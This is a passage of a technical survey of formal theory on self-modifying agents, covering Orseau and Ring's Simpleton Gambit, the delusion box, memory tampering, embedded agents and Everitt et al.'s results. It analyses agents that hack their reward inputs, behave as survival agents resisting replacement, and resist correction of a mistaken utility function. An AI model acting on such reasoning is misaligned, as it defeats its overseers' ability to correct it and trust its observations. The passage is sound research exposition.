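Orseau and Ring call these "arguments" because full proofs would have needed much more formalism and space. They also concede that such agents could count as optimal by definition, because the agents choose whatever has the highest expected value. Statement 1 is therefore mainly a check that equation (4) expresses what its designers meant.

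The claim that the agent may never need to rewrite itself depends on two further conditions. One is that imitating another program takes no extra time. This holds for the executor, which does everything instantly. On a real computer, a slow program that imitates a fast one is still slow, and Schmidhuber's machine rewrites itself largely to gain speed. Equation (4) gives no value to speed, so it cannot explain why a real machine would benefit from rewriting itself to run faster.

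The other condition is that the agent and its later self must count rewards over the same steps. Hutter's AIXI has a fixed last step, so it counts rewards over the same steps throughout its life. The reinforcement-learning agent here looks $m$ steps ahead from its current step, so its window moves. Suppose the agent lives for three steps and $m = 1$. At step one it counts rewards at steps one and two, and at step two it counts rewards at steps two and three. The reward at step one is 0. At step two the agent can take a reward of 0.6 or wait for a reward of 1 at step three.

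If the agent keeps its program, it will wait at step two, because 1 exceeds 0.6. But at step one, the reward at step three is outside the window, so keeping the program is worth 0, and installing a program that takes the 0.6 is worth 0.6. The agent therefore rewrites itself at step one and ends with 0.6 instead of 1. The rewrite is optimal by the agent's standard at step one, as Statement 1 claims, but the agent does need to make it. The goal-seeking agent avoids this conflict because its weights halve at each step, so the relative importance of two future steps never changes. The knowledge-seeking agent should be more prone to the conflict, because it puts all its weight on a single step, and that step changes each time it decides.

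### The Simpleton Gambit

In the second half of the paper, the environment cannot alter the agent's program but can read it, and so can reward or punish the agent for having that program. Orseau and Ring tested their agents with an offer they named the Simpleton Gambit.

Orseau and Ring introduce the idea with a question to the reader. Suppose a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you no more intelligent than a stone, with a small chance that it will go wrong. Would you accept? For an agent, the operation replaces its program with one that always takes action 0, and the promise is that the universe will then give it the highest possible utility at every later step.

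An agent that accepts a genuine offer correctly predicts that the installed program will only ever output 0 and that this output will earn the maximum for ever, so it is not making AIXI's planning mistake. Its utility function places no value on intelligence for its own sake. People who would refuse the operation presumably care about something besides happiness. Schmidhuber had accepted a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine.

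In the LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, AlexMennen points out that an agent will do very badly if it wrongly believes it is facing the gambit and accepts, because it will no longer be able to act.

### When the reinforcement-learning agent accepts

Let $q_A$ be the universe in which the offer is genuine, and let $p$ be its share of the total weight of the universes that fit the history so far. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the agent would get in $q_A$ if it refused. Orseau and Ring compare the minimum possible value of accepting with the maximum possible value of refusing.

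Accepting earns 1 at each step if the offer is genuine. In every other universe it earns at least 0. Over $m$ steps, accepting is therefore worth at least $mp$. Refusing earns $\bar r$ per step in $q_A$, and at most 1 per step in every other universe, so it is worth at most $m(1-p) + m\bar r p$. The agent is certain to accept if

$$mp > m(1 - p) + m \bar r p$$

Dividing by $m$ and collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(2 - \bar r) > 1$, or

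$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that would earn no reward by refusing accepts the offer if it gives the genuine universe more than half of the weight. The more reward it would earn by refusing, the more weight it must give that universe before it accepts. Orseau and Ring consider the condition easy to satisfy unless $\bar r$ is close to 1, when the offer is less attractive anyway.

These bounds favor refusal because they assume that a refusing agent would get the maximum reward in every universe except $q_A$. A less extreme assumption is that refusing earns $\bar r$ per step in every universe and accepting a false offer earns nothing. Accepting is then worth $p$ per step, so the agent accepts whenever $p$ exceeds $\bar r$.

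| Average reward without the deal | Share at which Orseau and Ring's bounds guarantee acceptance | Share needed if refusing earns the average everywhere and a false offer earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 50% | Any share above 0 |
| 0.5 | Above 67% | Above 50% |
| 0.9 | Above 91% | Above 90% |

AIXI's original equation would make it much more reckless than Orseau and Ring's agent, which takes into account what it would lose if the offer were false. The equation assumes that AIXI will still be choosing its actions after the operation, so AIXI appears to lose nothing by accepting a false offer. With an average reward of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the offer is genuine, AIXI would value acceptance at $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$ per step, against 0.5 for refusal, and would accept. Under the assumptions in the last column, acceptance is actually worth 0.01. Unless universes that stop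 responding have enough weight in its mixture, AIXI accepts on almost any chance of success.

It is less clear whether a learning agent would ever become confident enough. Orseau and Ring assume that it understands the proposal, meaning that $q_A$ already has a large share of the weight. But another universe, $q_F$, could match $q_A$ except that it gives no reward after the operation. The two predict the same observations until the agent accepts, so experience cannot change their relative weights. If their programs are equally long, $q_A$ can never have more than half of the total weight, and Orseau and Ring's condition is never met. An agent with a low average reward might still accept, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their Statement 3, that the reinforcement-learning agent accepts the gambit, is convincing for the informed agent and for a learner whose prior happens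 to give more weight to genuine offers.

### How the other agents respond

For the goal-seeking agent, the gambit is a universe in which it can achieve its goal only by becoming a simpleton. The informed agent accepts immediately. The learning agent first tries everything else, and each failure eliminates the universes in which what it tried would have worked. It accepts once the universes that require the rewrite have more than half of the remaining weight. This is also the reinforcement-learning agent's threshold when its average reward is 0, which is what the goal-seeking agent earns if it never reaches its goal. Orseau and Ring limit the claim to some goals, since a universe of this kind may not exist for every goal.

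The prediction-seeking agent is offered observations that are easy to predict if it accepts the rewrite and highly complex if it refuses. The informed version accepts. Orseau and Ring could not decide whether the learning version would, because it might come to predict well without the deal. In the companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they explain that each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true universe is a program of 100 bits with weight $2^{-100}$, the agent can therefore only ever make about 100 mistakes. By the time it knows enough to recognise the offer, it may have little left to gain from accepting.

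That argument seems too favourable to the learner. The agent may make far fewer mistakes learning that a rewrite would make everything predictable than learning the details of a complex universe, and it would then have a reason to accept the rewrite early. The companion paper uses similar reasoning to conclude that a prediction-seeking agent would use a delusion box to alter its own observations.

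The knowledge-seeking agent receives the reverse offer, in which observations become highly complex after the rewrite and stay very simple without it. Orseau and Ring argue that the agent accepts. If it refuses for a long time, it learns nearly everything its ordinary actions can reveal. Once those actions can provide less than some small amount $\varepsilon$ of further information, and the rewrite could still distinguish between universes that each have a weight of more than $\varepsilon$, accepting the rewrite becomes the most informative action.

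The knowledge-seeking agent would make itself stupid in order to learn because its utility depends only on the history. A complex series of observations rules out many universes, even if no program is left that can draw that conclusion. The present agent would therefore give that future a high score, although the simple program it installs would know nothing. The prediction-seeking agent's utility similarly uses the prior $\rho$ to define a correct prediction and ignores what the installed program can do. Designers who wanted either agent to remain knowledgeable would need to give it a utility function that refers to its own later abilities.

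No environment can make the survival agent this offer, because the gambit promises maximum utility in return for a rewrite, and any rewrite reduces this agent's utility to 0. The drawback is that the agent would also refuse a rewrite that corrected a serious fault. Orseau and Ring remark that an environment that can only read the agent's program poses no threat to it.

Orseau and Ring concluded with the impression that sufficiently complex agents will take the gambit, and that agents with simpler behaviour are harder to pressure. Their arguments do not really support a distinction based on complexity. The goal-seeking agent could have a goal as simple as seeing a light go on, and it would still accept the gambit if that were the only way to turn on the light. Each agent's choice depends on whether its utility function gives a high score to the history that follows the rewrite. Their arguments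 better support the observation that an environment able only to read a program can still cause its destruction, by giving the agent an incentive to destroy it.

### The search for a standard of success

Hutter had called a learning agent asymptotically optimal if its share of mistakes tends towards zero. The learner makes a mistake when it chooses a different action from the one the informed agent would choose given the same history. Because the two are compared on the same history, one early error, such as a step that closed off part of the environment, does not count against all of the learner's later actions.

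A self-modifying agent can meet this standard trivially. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must have done the same, because the two are compared from the same history. Both then output 0 at every step, so the learner makes no further mistakes. By this measure, an agent does best to destroy its own intelligence as early as possible.

Orseau and Ring tried an informal replacement in which the informed agent still follows the learner's sequence of actions but does not modify itself when the learner does, so it can still act well. The learner is then responsible for all the mistakes that its self-modification causes.

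Orseau and Ring argue in their Statement 2 that, by this standard, the reinforcement-learning agent cannot be optimal in all environments. In their argument, the agent receives the offer at every step. If it never accepts, it keeps making a mistake in a universe where the offer is genuine. If it ever accepts, it may be in a universe where the offer is false, and there it will output 0 for ever while the unmodified informed agent can still earn reward. They wrote that they could not find any notion of optimality without problems.

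Part of this difficulty would arise even without self-modification. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to no reward. If nothing distinguishes the doors in advance, no learner can choose correctly both in a universe where the left door is good and in one where the right door is good. The agent can still meet a standard that doesn't count past mistakes, because it can act as well as possible in the room where it ends up. That standard fails for the simpleton because the agent has also lost its ability to choose, so comparing agents from that point measures nothing. The replacement standard makes the comparison meaningful again but counts irreversible mistakes, so no agent can meet it in every universe.

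### What the oracle leaves out

Equation (4) answers the objection that AIXI plans as if the same maximiser will always be in control, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that AIXI's hypotheses leave out its own program. The universes in $\rho$ are computable, and in the second half of the paper they can read the agent's code. They cannot run it, because that requires the executor, which is not part of any computable universe. A universe containing a second agent of this kind, with its own executor, would also be outside the agent's hypotheses. Orseau and Ring put the program's text inside the world but left the machine that runs it outside, so a Cartesian boundary remains between the two.

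The executor also needs a more careful definition than the paper gives. To choose a successor, $c_0$ must determine what every candidate program would output, including candidates that never halt, so it must be able to detect when a program runs forever. If the candidates have the same ability, one could query what the executor will output when it runs that candidate, and then output something else. No executor could answer that query correctly. A rigorous version would have to restrict what programs can query or give the executor a rule for such cases. Orseau and Ring do not discuss the problem, which does not affect simple candidates such as the one in the two-step example.

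Most importantly, the executor removes the question of trust, because it lets the agent calculate exactly what any successor would do after any history, over the whole period the agent cares about. The agent can evaluate those actions one by one, so it doesn't need a general reason to believe that the successor's conclusions are correct. The third objection, that a reasoner relying on proofs cannot vouch for a successor with the same proof system, therefore does not arise.

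A real machine cannot work like this. There are about $2^{80{,}000}$ texts of 10 kilobytes, or roughly $10^{24{,}000}$, and equation (4) requires the agent to follow each one through every possible history. Even with a single candidate, a machine cannot run a successor as powerful as itself through all its possible futures before deciding whether to install it. It has to judge the successor without seeing all of its behaviour, for example by testing it on a sample of cases or proving something about its code.

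Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examined agents that use proofs to approve rewrites of themselves, in a model based on a later framework by Orseau and Ring. An agent in that framework treats its future versions as part of the environment, so it has to convince itself that they will behave well. If it approves a rewrite only when it has a proof that the rewrite is safe, and the successor will rely on proofs in the same formal theory, it runs into the Löbian obstacle and cannot justify even some obviously safe rewrites.

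## Agents whose code and memory the environment can change, 2011 to 2012

In Orseau and Ring's first paper of 2011, the environment could read an agent's program but not alter it, and the agent could not tamper with its own observations. Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, first lets the agent rewrite what it observes, then lets the environment rewrite the agent's program. In 2012 they extended this treatment to the agent's memory, and finally to the computer that runs the agent.

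### The delusion box

A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon discover that it does best by turning in circles. Ring and Orseau use this example to introduce a more extreme shortcut, in which the agent takes control of its own inputs. They split the environment into two parts. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$ in the usual way, and a device called the delusion box applies a function $d_t$ to it before the agent receives it:

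$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent supplies the function as part of each action. An action is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action on the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, which changes nothing. The agent does not initially know that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring. A robot could build a crude delusion box by holding a photograph of finished parts up to its own camera.

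For the reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest alone. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ its average reward per step without the box. The bounds are then the same as for the Simpleton Gambit: using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1 - p)$. The agent is therefore certain to use the box once

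$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The agent can reach this threshold much more easily than it could for the gambit. It can switch the box on for one step, observe a reward of 1 and switch it off again, which eliminates the universes that contain no box. The gambit allowed no such trial because accepting it was irreversible. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made $p$ high enough. This may not hold, because an agent of this type can stop exploring in some environments, and an agent that never came across the box would never use it.

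The goal-seeking agent has a much lower threshold. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and the value of reaching the goal halves with every step. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal, and $l$ the number of actions the agent would need without the box. Programming the box to produce the series is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$, and working towards the goal honestly is worth at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once

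$$p > 2^{\,n - l}$$

Suppose the goal needs 5 observations through the box or 10 actions without it. Using the box is worth at least $p/32$, and not using it is worth at most $1/1024$, so the agent will use the box whenever $p$ exceeds $1/32$, or about 3%. This threshold is slightly too high because it treats a failed attempt as worthless. If the agent could lose five steps on a failed attempt and then reach its goal honestly in ten, the threshold would be $1/33$. The threshold is low because each step saved doubles the value of success. If the honest route were as short as the faked one, the threshold would be 1, and the agent would gain nothing by using the box.

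Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour to drug use, as Dai had in 2002, but point out that this agent can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves, because they have to replace their observations altogether. Yudkowsky had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to Dixon-Luinenburg's (2020) entry on LessWrong's wiki. Ring and Orseau added a comparison between agents with different aims, and found one that would not regularly use the box.

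The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by eliminating hypotheses about its universe. A program that the agent wrote for the delusion box cannot teach it anything about the inner environment because, as Orseau later explained to Muehlhauser, the agent already knows what it would be introducing. The box also cannot add information by transforming real observations, because any two environments that produce the same observation still look the same after the transformation. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent might switch the box on a few times to find out how it works but would not use it consistently. Their formal statement covers only the informed version of the agent, which knows the true universe, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

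### Why a proof of higher utility does not help

In a footnote, Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine's design would not prevent it from using the box. They don't explain why, but the reason follows from Schmidhuber's target theorem, which requires a rewrite to have higher expected utility than carrying on as before. Utility is typically the sum of the rewards the machine receives. Suppose a machine with 1,000 steps left earns 0.5 per step from the inner environment. If a rewrite sets the box to a constant reward of 1, the machine will collect nearly 1,000 instead of 500. The target theorem is then true, and a machine with accurate axioms about the box may well be able to prove it.

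The proof requirement blocks rewrites that only appear to increase the sum, but this rewrite does increase it. Schmidhuber's argument that the machine would never adopt a bogus utility function does not apply, because the utility function stays the same and only its input changes. In any case, the machine's solver could operate the box through its ordinary outputs, which need no proof.

Orseau also told Muehlhauser that nobody had formalised the Gödel machine enough to establish whether and how it works. He thought searching for a proof about each candidate would turn an exponential search into something like a double-exponential one.

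A different utility function could remove the incentive to use the box. Schmidhuber's formalism allows utility to depend on the state of the environment, so a designer could in principle reward the number of parts the robot has really assembled. A correct proof would then show that holding up a photograph would not increase utility. This resembles Dai's 2002 proposal that an agent's objectives should refer to the world and not only to what the agent perceives. However, "parts really assembled" is hard to define for a machine that knows the world only through its observations.

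Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to do this. His agent first learns a model $q_0$, the single program that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the internal states $z$ that the model attributes to the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

In Hibbard's own example, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from that belief that they were happy. The agent's actions matter because they include the instructions to the box. If a robot has just programmed the box to display finished parts, a good model will not imply that the parts exist.

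The drawback of this approach is that the designer must describe what matters before the agent has learned the model in which it will look for those things. The description may match nothing in the model, or match the wrong thing. Hibbard acknowledged that the method would not work in arbitrary environments and that he had demonstrated it with two examples instead of a general proof. He also observed that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, were not complete proofs.

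### When the environment can overwrite the program

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau allow the environment to write to the agent's code. An action now has three parts, which are a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposal for the agent's next program. The environment replies with an observation $o''$ and the program $c$ that will actually run, which may differ from the one the agent proposed. As in the first paper, an oracle runs the program instantly. With $h' = hao$, the value of an action is

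$$v_t(h, a) = \sum_{o = \langle o'', c \rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\Big[\, w(t, |h'|)\, u(h') + v_t\big(h', c(h')\big) \,\Big]$$

In equation (4) of the first paper, the agent itself chose $c$. Here $c$ arrives with the observation, so the agent has to consider each program that might replace its own and how likely each replacement is.

Suppose an action at step one gives a reward of 0.2 but exposes the agent to a virus, which has a probability $p$ of installing a program that always outputs 0. At step two, output 1 earns a reward of 1 and output 0 earns nothing. The action's expected total reward is $0.2 + (1 - p) = 1.2 - p$, compared with 1 for staying away, so the agent avoids the virus if $p$ is above 0.2. The agent can also learn about such dangers from temporary damage, because if the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it, the history includes what happened.

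That kind of learning can make an agent too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers such an environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the environment later became harmless, or action 0 became the only way to learn about a greater danger, the agent would not find out.

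### When seeking reward amounts to seeking survival

The paper's best-known claim is that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, whose only task is to preserve its original program. The argument depends on these conditions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
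- The box can alter the reward without hiding anything else, so the agent still receives full information about the inner environment, including the true reward.
- Both agents count utility over the same number of steps.
- Both agents are the informed versions, which already know the true universe.

While the original program is running, it sets the box to a reward of 1, because anything less would not be optimal. If the environment has installed the simpleton, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its original program is in place, which is also when the survival agent gains utility. Two agents with the same utility function, horizon and knowledge choose the same actions. The reward depends on the program one step earlier than the survival agent's utility does, so the agent actually matches a survival agent that looks one step less far ahead.

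Ring and Orseau's result suggests that an agent can hack its reward and still try to survive, although Hutter had expected AIXI's interest in survival to discourage such hacking. Once the agent controls its reward, its main remaining task is to keep that control, and it can use all its intelligence to do so.

Ring and Orseau think the result applies more generally, and that real reinforcement learners with such a box could "under reasonable circumstances" behave precisely like survival agents. This equivalence depends largely on the first condition, however. If there were a third possible program, as simple as the simpleton, that always set the box to 1, a reinforcement-learning agent would not object to being replaced by it, while the survival agent would resist. The reinforcement-learning agent would even prefer a replacement that defended the box better. It values its program only as a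 means of keeping the reward at 1, so the equivalence holds only if no other program can keep it there.

The result is weaker for the other agents. The goal-seeking agent may have to replace its observations to satisfy its goal, but it also needs real observations to notice threats. It might first seek a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box long enough to reach its goal. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar conflict, because watching for danger means accepting observations it may fail to predict.

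To show that the knowledge-seeking agent does not become a survival agent, Ring and Orseau consider a simpler, related agent that gains utility whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that if the environment replaces this agent's program, all later observations are a predictable 0. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its original program, which it needs in order to be surprised. But a safe agent that observes nothing unexpected gains no utility, so it has to keep investigating the inner environment and may have to take some risks to do so.

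### The case for knowledge-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to be an artificial general intelligence. This conclusion looks doubtful because Orseau and Ring (2011) argue in their other paper that the same agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit.

The two papers make opposite assumptions about what a knowledge-seeking agent observes after it loses its intelligence. In the argument about survival, the damaged agent receives only predictable observations, so it has a strong reason to avoid damage. In the gambit, complex observations come only after the rewrite, so an agent with the same utility function has a strong reason to damage itself. Whether the agent protects its program therefore depends on whether the informative observations come while the program is intact or after it is damaged, which the agent's designers may not control.

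Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent worked properly only in deterministic environments and could mistake noise for information elsewhere. He told Muehlhauser that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well regard this as a form of self-delusion. By then he was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on an agent for all computable random environments, which he said did not have this defect. Handling noise better would not by itself remove the incentive in the gambit, where the complex observations do distinguish between universes.

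A more practical objection is that this agent, which Ring and Orseau praise for behaving as designed, is designed only to learn. Hibbard pointed out that its utility function is very specialised, whereas people will want agents for many purposes. Knowing that this agent would not cheat is little help to someone who wants a robot to assemble parts.

### What an agent can trust of its memory

The agents of 2011 calculated values from a history that nobody could falsify. In 2012, Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* removed this protection. In their model, the environment rewrites the agent's whole memory at every step, and the agent acts on whatever it finds there. To study this problem separately, they assume that the agent's program remains safe from modification.

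An agent with unlimited computing power can detect some forgeries. It works out what it would have done after each recorded observation and compares this with the recorded actions. If any differ, the record must be false. But an environment can pass this test by letting the agent act normally and then deleting part of the record. For example, it might let the agent run for ten steps, erase the last five, change the final remaining observation and repeat the process. Every recorded action is one the agent would have taken, yet the environment can make an unlimited number of changes.

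Orseau and Ring next suppose that the agent has a reliable clock, which would reveal the missing steps. The environment must then invent a complete history of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done in that history. This eventually becomes possible for a prediction-seeking agent. If the agent observes only zeros, or only ones, then after enough steps it predicts perfectly and its behaviour becomes computable. An environment can then switch the agent's memory between a complete all-zeros history and a complete all-ones history at every step, and neither history contains any evidence of the other. Orseau and Ring argue that the reinforcement-learning agent has the same weakness, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour.

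Ring and Orseau argue that an environment can deceive the knowledge-seeking agent in this way only a finite number of times. Suppose an environment could always predict the agent's next action. A second environment could then respond identically to that action but differently to some other action. The agent would never take the other action, so it would never tell the two environments apart. But Orseau had proved that this agent does learn to distinguish such environments, so an environment cannot consistently predict its actions. Ring and Orseau acknowledge a gap in the argument, because an environment might be able to turn a real history into a convincing false one without predicting anything, for instance by systematically swapping symbols.

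Editable memory also undermines AIXI's trust in its own future reasoning. That trust comes from the rules of probability and assumes that AIXI will later reason from the same history with new percepts added. If the environment can edit the history, the later AIXI may follow the same rules and still reach conclusions that the present AIXI has no reason to accept. This problem is separate from the one posed by Löb's theorem, since the reasoning is reliable and only the history is wrong.

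Another consequence is that the best agent may need to act at random. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step. A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, always does the same thing when its memory is the same. The environment observes which action this is, and from then on gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The deterministic agent then gets no further reward, while an agent that tosses a coin at each step gets an average of 0.5 per step.

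Orseau and Ring then tried to design an agent that allows for the possibility of altered memories. To choose well, it would have to estimate which environments could have produced its present memory. That depends on its past actions, which it no longer reliably knows, and those actions depended on earlier memories in turn. They avoided this regress by averaging over every possible sequence of actions. The probability of a memory state $m$ becomes

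$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_{q,\,t,\,a_{1:t}\,:\; q(a_{1:t})_t = m} w_q\, \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\, |A|^t}$$

The sum covers every environment $q$, time $t$ and action sequence that would lead to $m$. Here $w_q$ is the weight of environment $q$, $|A|^t$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$, and $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ is a weight that decreases with time. The agent needs this last weight because it does not know how long it has been running.

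An agent with two possible actions might find that its memory consists of ten ones. The environment may have written a one at each step whatever the agent did, or it may have copied the agent's actions into memory. Only one of the 1,024 sequences of ten actions would produce ten ones by copying, so if the two environments have equal prior weight, the first contributes 1,024 times as much to the probability.

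This calculation leaves out what the agent could know about its own program. If that program would have chosen the first action every time, and the copying environment records that action as a one, copying would produce exactly ten ones. By averaging over all sequences, the agent treats its earlier self as a random process and excludes its own program from its hypotheses, much as AIXI does. Orseau and Ring did not regard their formula as final, and thought there might be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

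### An agent computed by its environment

Even in the memory paper, the machine that runs the agent remains outside the environment. Orseau thought this traditional model was adequate for many purposes. He told Muehlhauser that such an agent can predict that an anvil would destroy its body, since its sensors and limbs belong to the environment. The model fails once something such as heat, drugs or an intruder who edits the code can affect the process that chooses the actions.

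Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) puts the agent's computation inside the environment too. It treats the agent as the contents of a block of memory in the world, which the world processes along with everything else. The paper starts from two earlier ideas. Legg defined a measure of intelligence on which AIXI gets the highest possible score, although a real AIXI would compute forever without acting. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality looks for the best program that a particular computer can run in the time available, but keeps the computer separate from the environment.

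Write $\pi_1$ for the initial contents of the block, $\pi_t$ for its contents at step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ for the whole sequence up to that step. Their definition of the best agent is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\Big[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the designers' best estimate of how the world behaves, $u$ scores what has happened so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains all programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, where $\tilde l$ is the length of the longest program the designers are prepared to write. This limit applies only at the start, because the agent may later acquire more memory. The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computation takes place.

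The formulas differ in how they treat the agent's later behaviour:

| Formula | What determines later actions in the calculation | What runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The same maximiser | A machine outside the environment |
| Equation (4), 2011 | The program the agent has installed | An oracle outside the environment |
| The version with writable code, 2011 | The program the environment returns | An oracle outside the environment |
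| Space-time embedded intelligence, 2012 | Whatever the environment does with the agent's memory | The environment |

The last formula has a single maximum, over the initial program, and everything after that is prediction, so it avoids AIXI's planning mistake. It also has no Cartesian boundary, because actions and observations are just changes in a shared memory. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and there may be no clear boundary between it and the rest of the grid.

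When an agent is embedded in its environment, the environment contains the agent's code. For any such agent, there is therefore an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. This means no embedded reinforcement learner can do at least as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

### Who does the reasoning

The formula defines the best program by its results, without describing how that program works. Suppose a fault has a 30% chance of wiping the agent's memory after step one. Program A ignores the risk and earns 1 at step two if it survives, so its value is 0.7. Program B spends step one making a backup, so it always earns 0.9. The formula selects B. But B could be a short fixed routine that makes backups without representing faults, probabilities or itself, because the calculation that backups are worthwhile is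 already in the formula.

Orseau and Ring write that genuine choice belongs only to whoever defines the initial program, such as its programmers. They would have to calculate what the world would do with each candidate program over its whole future. They cannot do this by simulation, because they and their computers are small parts of the same world. The formula is incomputable for them in practice, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. When critics said the framework was too difficult to use, Orseau answered that they should blame the real world instead.

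Orseau and Ring also discuss self-reference. An embedded agent changes its environment by calculating the consequences of its actions, so it has to take that calculation into account. They write that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely" because it gives each program a value and selects the program with the highest value. The best program will deal with self-reference as far as is useful in its environment.

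This is correct as a statement about the definition, but it does not solve the design problem. If the best program builds successors, its value in the formula includes everything they achieve, so a program that chooses them well scores higher. The formula does not specify whether the program should approve a successor because of a proof, a series of tests or a rule that its designers supplied. If the program uses proofs, Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about a successor that relies on the same proof system, a case that Fallenstein and Soares took up in 2014. The formula takes its maximum over programs that handle this difficulty well and programs that handle it badly, and it gives a designer no way to tell them apart except by predicting their entire futures.

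## How later formal work tested the three objections, 2014 to 2026

Orseau and Ring's equation (4) values a rewrite by what the installed program would do. They supported it with arguments but not full proofs. In 2016 Everitt, Hutter and colleagues proved results in a similar model about when an agent that can rewrite itself at any time will do so harmlessly. These results bear on the first objection, that AIXI plans as if the same maximiser will choose all its future actions.

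### Three ways to value a rewrite

A designer has to specify whether an agent calculates value as if its present program will choose later actions, or as if the program installed by a rewrite will. A rewrite can also change what the agent wants, so the designer has to specify whether its present or future utility function scores the results. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

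"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) calls an agent hedonistic if it scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The paper proves that such an agent can do no better than immediately adopt a utility function that always gives the highest possible score. A chess-playing agent, for example, would lose all interest in chess, though it might resist anyone who tried to restore its old utility function.

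Ignorant and realistic agents both score the future with their present utility function and differ only over who chooses the later actions. In the two-step example, where a rewrite earns 0.2 but costs the agent a later reward of 1, suppose that the rewrite also installs a utility function that gives every step a score of 1. The three calculations, without discounting, are then:

| Agent | Who chooses at step two, in the calculation | Utility function used | Value of rewriting | Value of leaving the program alone |
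|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Either program | Future | 2 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present program | Present | 1.2 | 1 |
| Realistic | The installed program | Present | 0.2 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent avoids harmful self-modification. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the value function accounts for the effects of a rewrite and evaluates them by the current utility function. They prove that if the first program maximises realistic value, every program that later runs will choose as well as the first would have, measured by the original utility function. This guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a later program may behave badly in situations that its predecessor has ruled out.

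Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, because realistic value is defined as expected performance. But they also prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe, however it breaks ties. This is stronger than Hibbard's 2012 result that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification and may break a tie by damaging themselves.

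The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on its rewrites. This assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit, which a realistic agent would still accept if the offer were good enough. Strictly, it also excludes the 0.2 in the two-step example, but the realistic calculation still gives the right answer there. The theorem does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its reward, which amounts to using a delusion box.

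Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers specified the wrong utility function. If they designed it to keep learning what to value, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. In 2003 Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI that could recognise a mistake in its own goals, but an agent that is safe in this theorem's sense would preserve the mistake.

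### Agents that choose almost optimally

Work published in 2020 showed that the harmlessness result fails for agents of bounded rationality. It examined agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have values slightly different from those of humans, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. The harm does not grow over time in the last three cases, but in the first, self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually pull an initially aligned agent away from human values.

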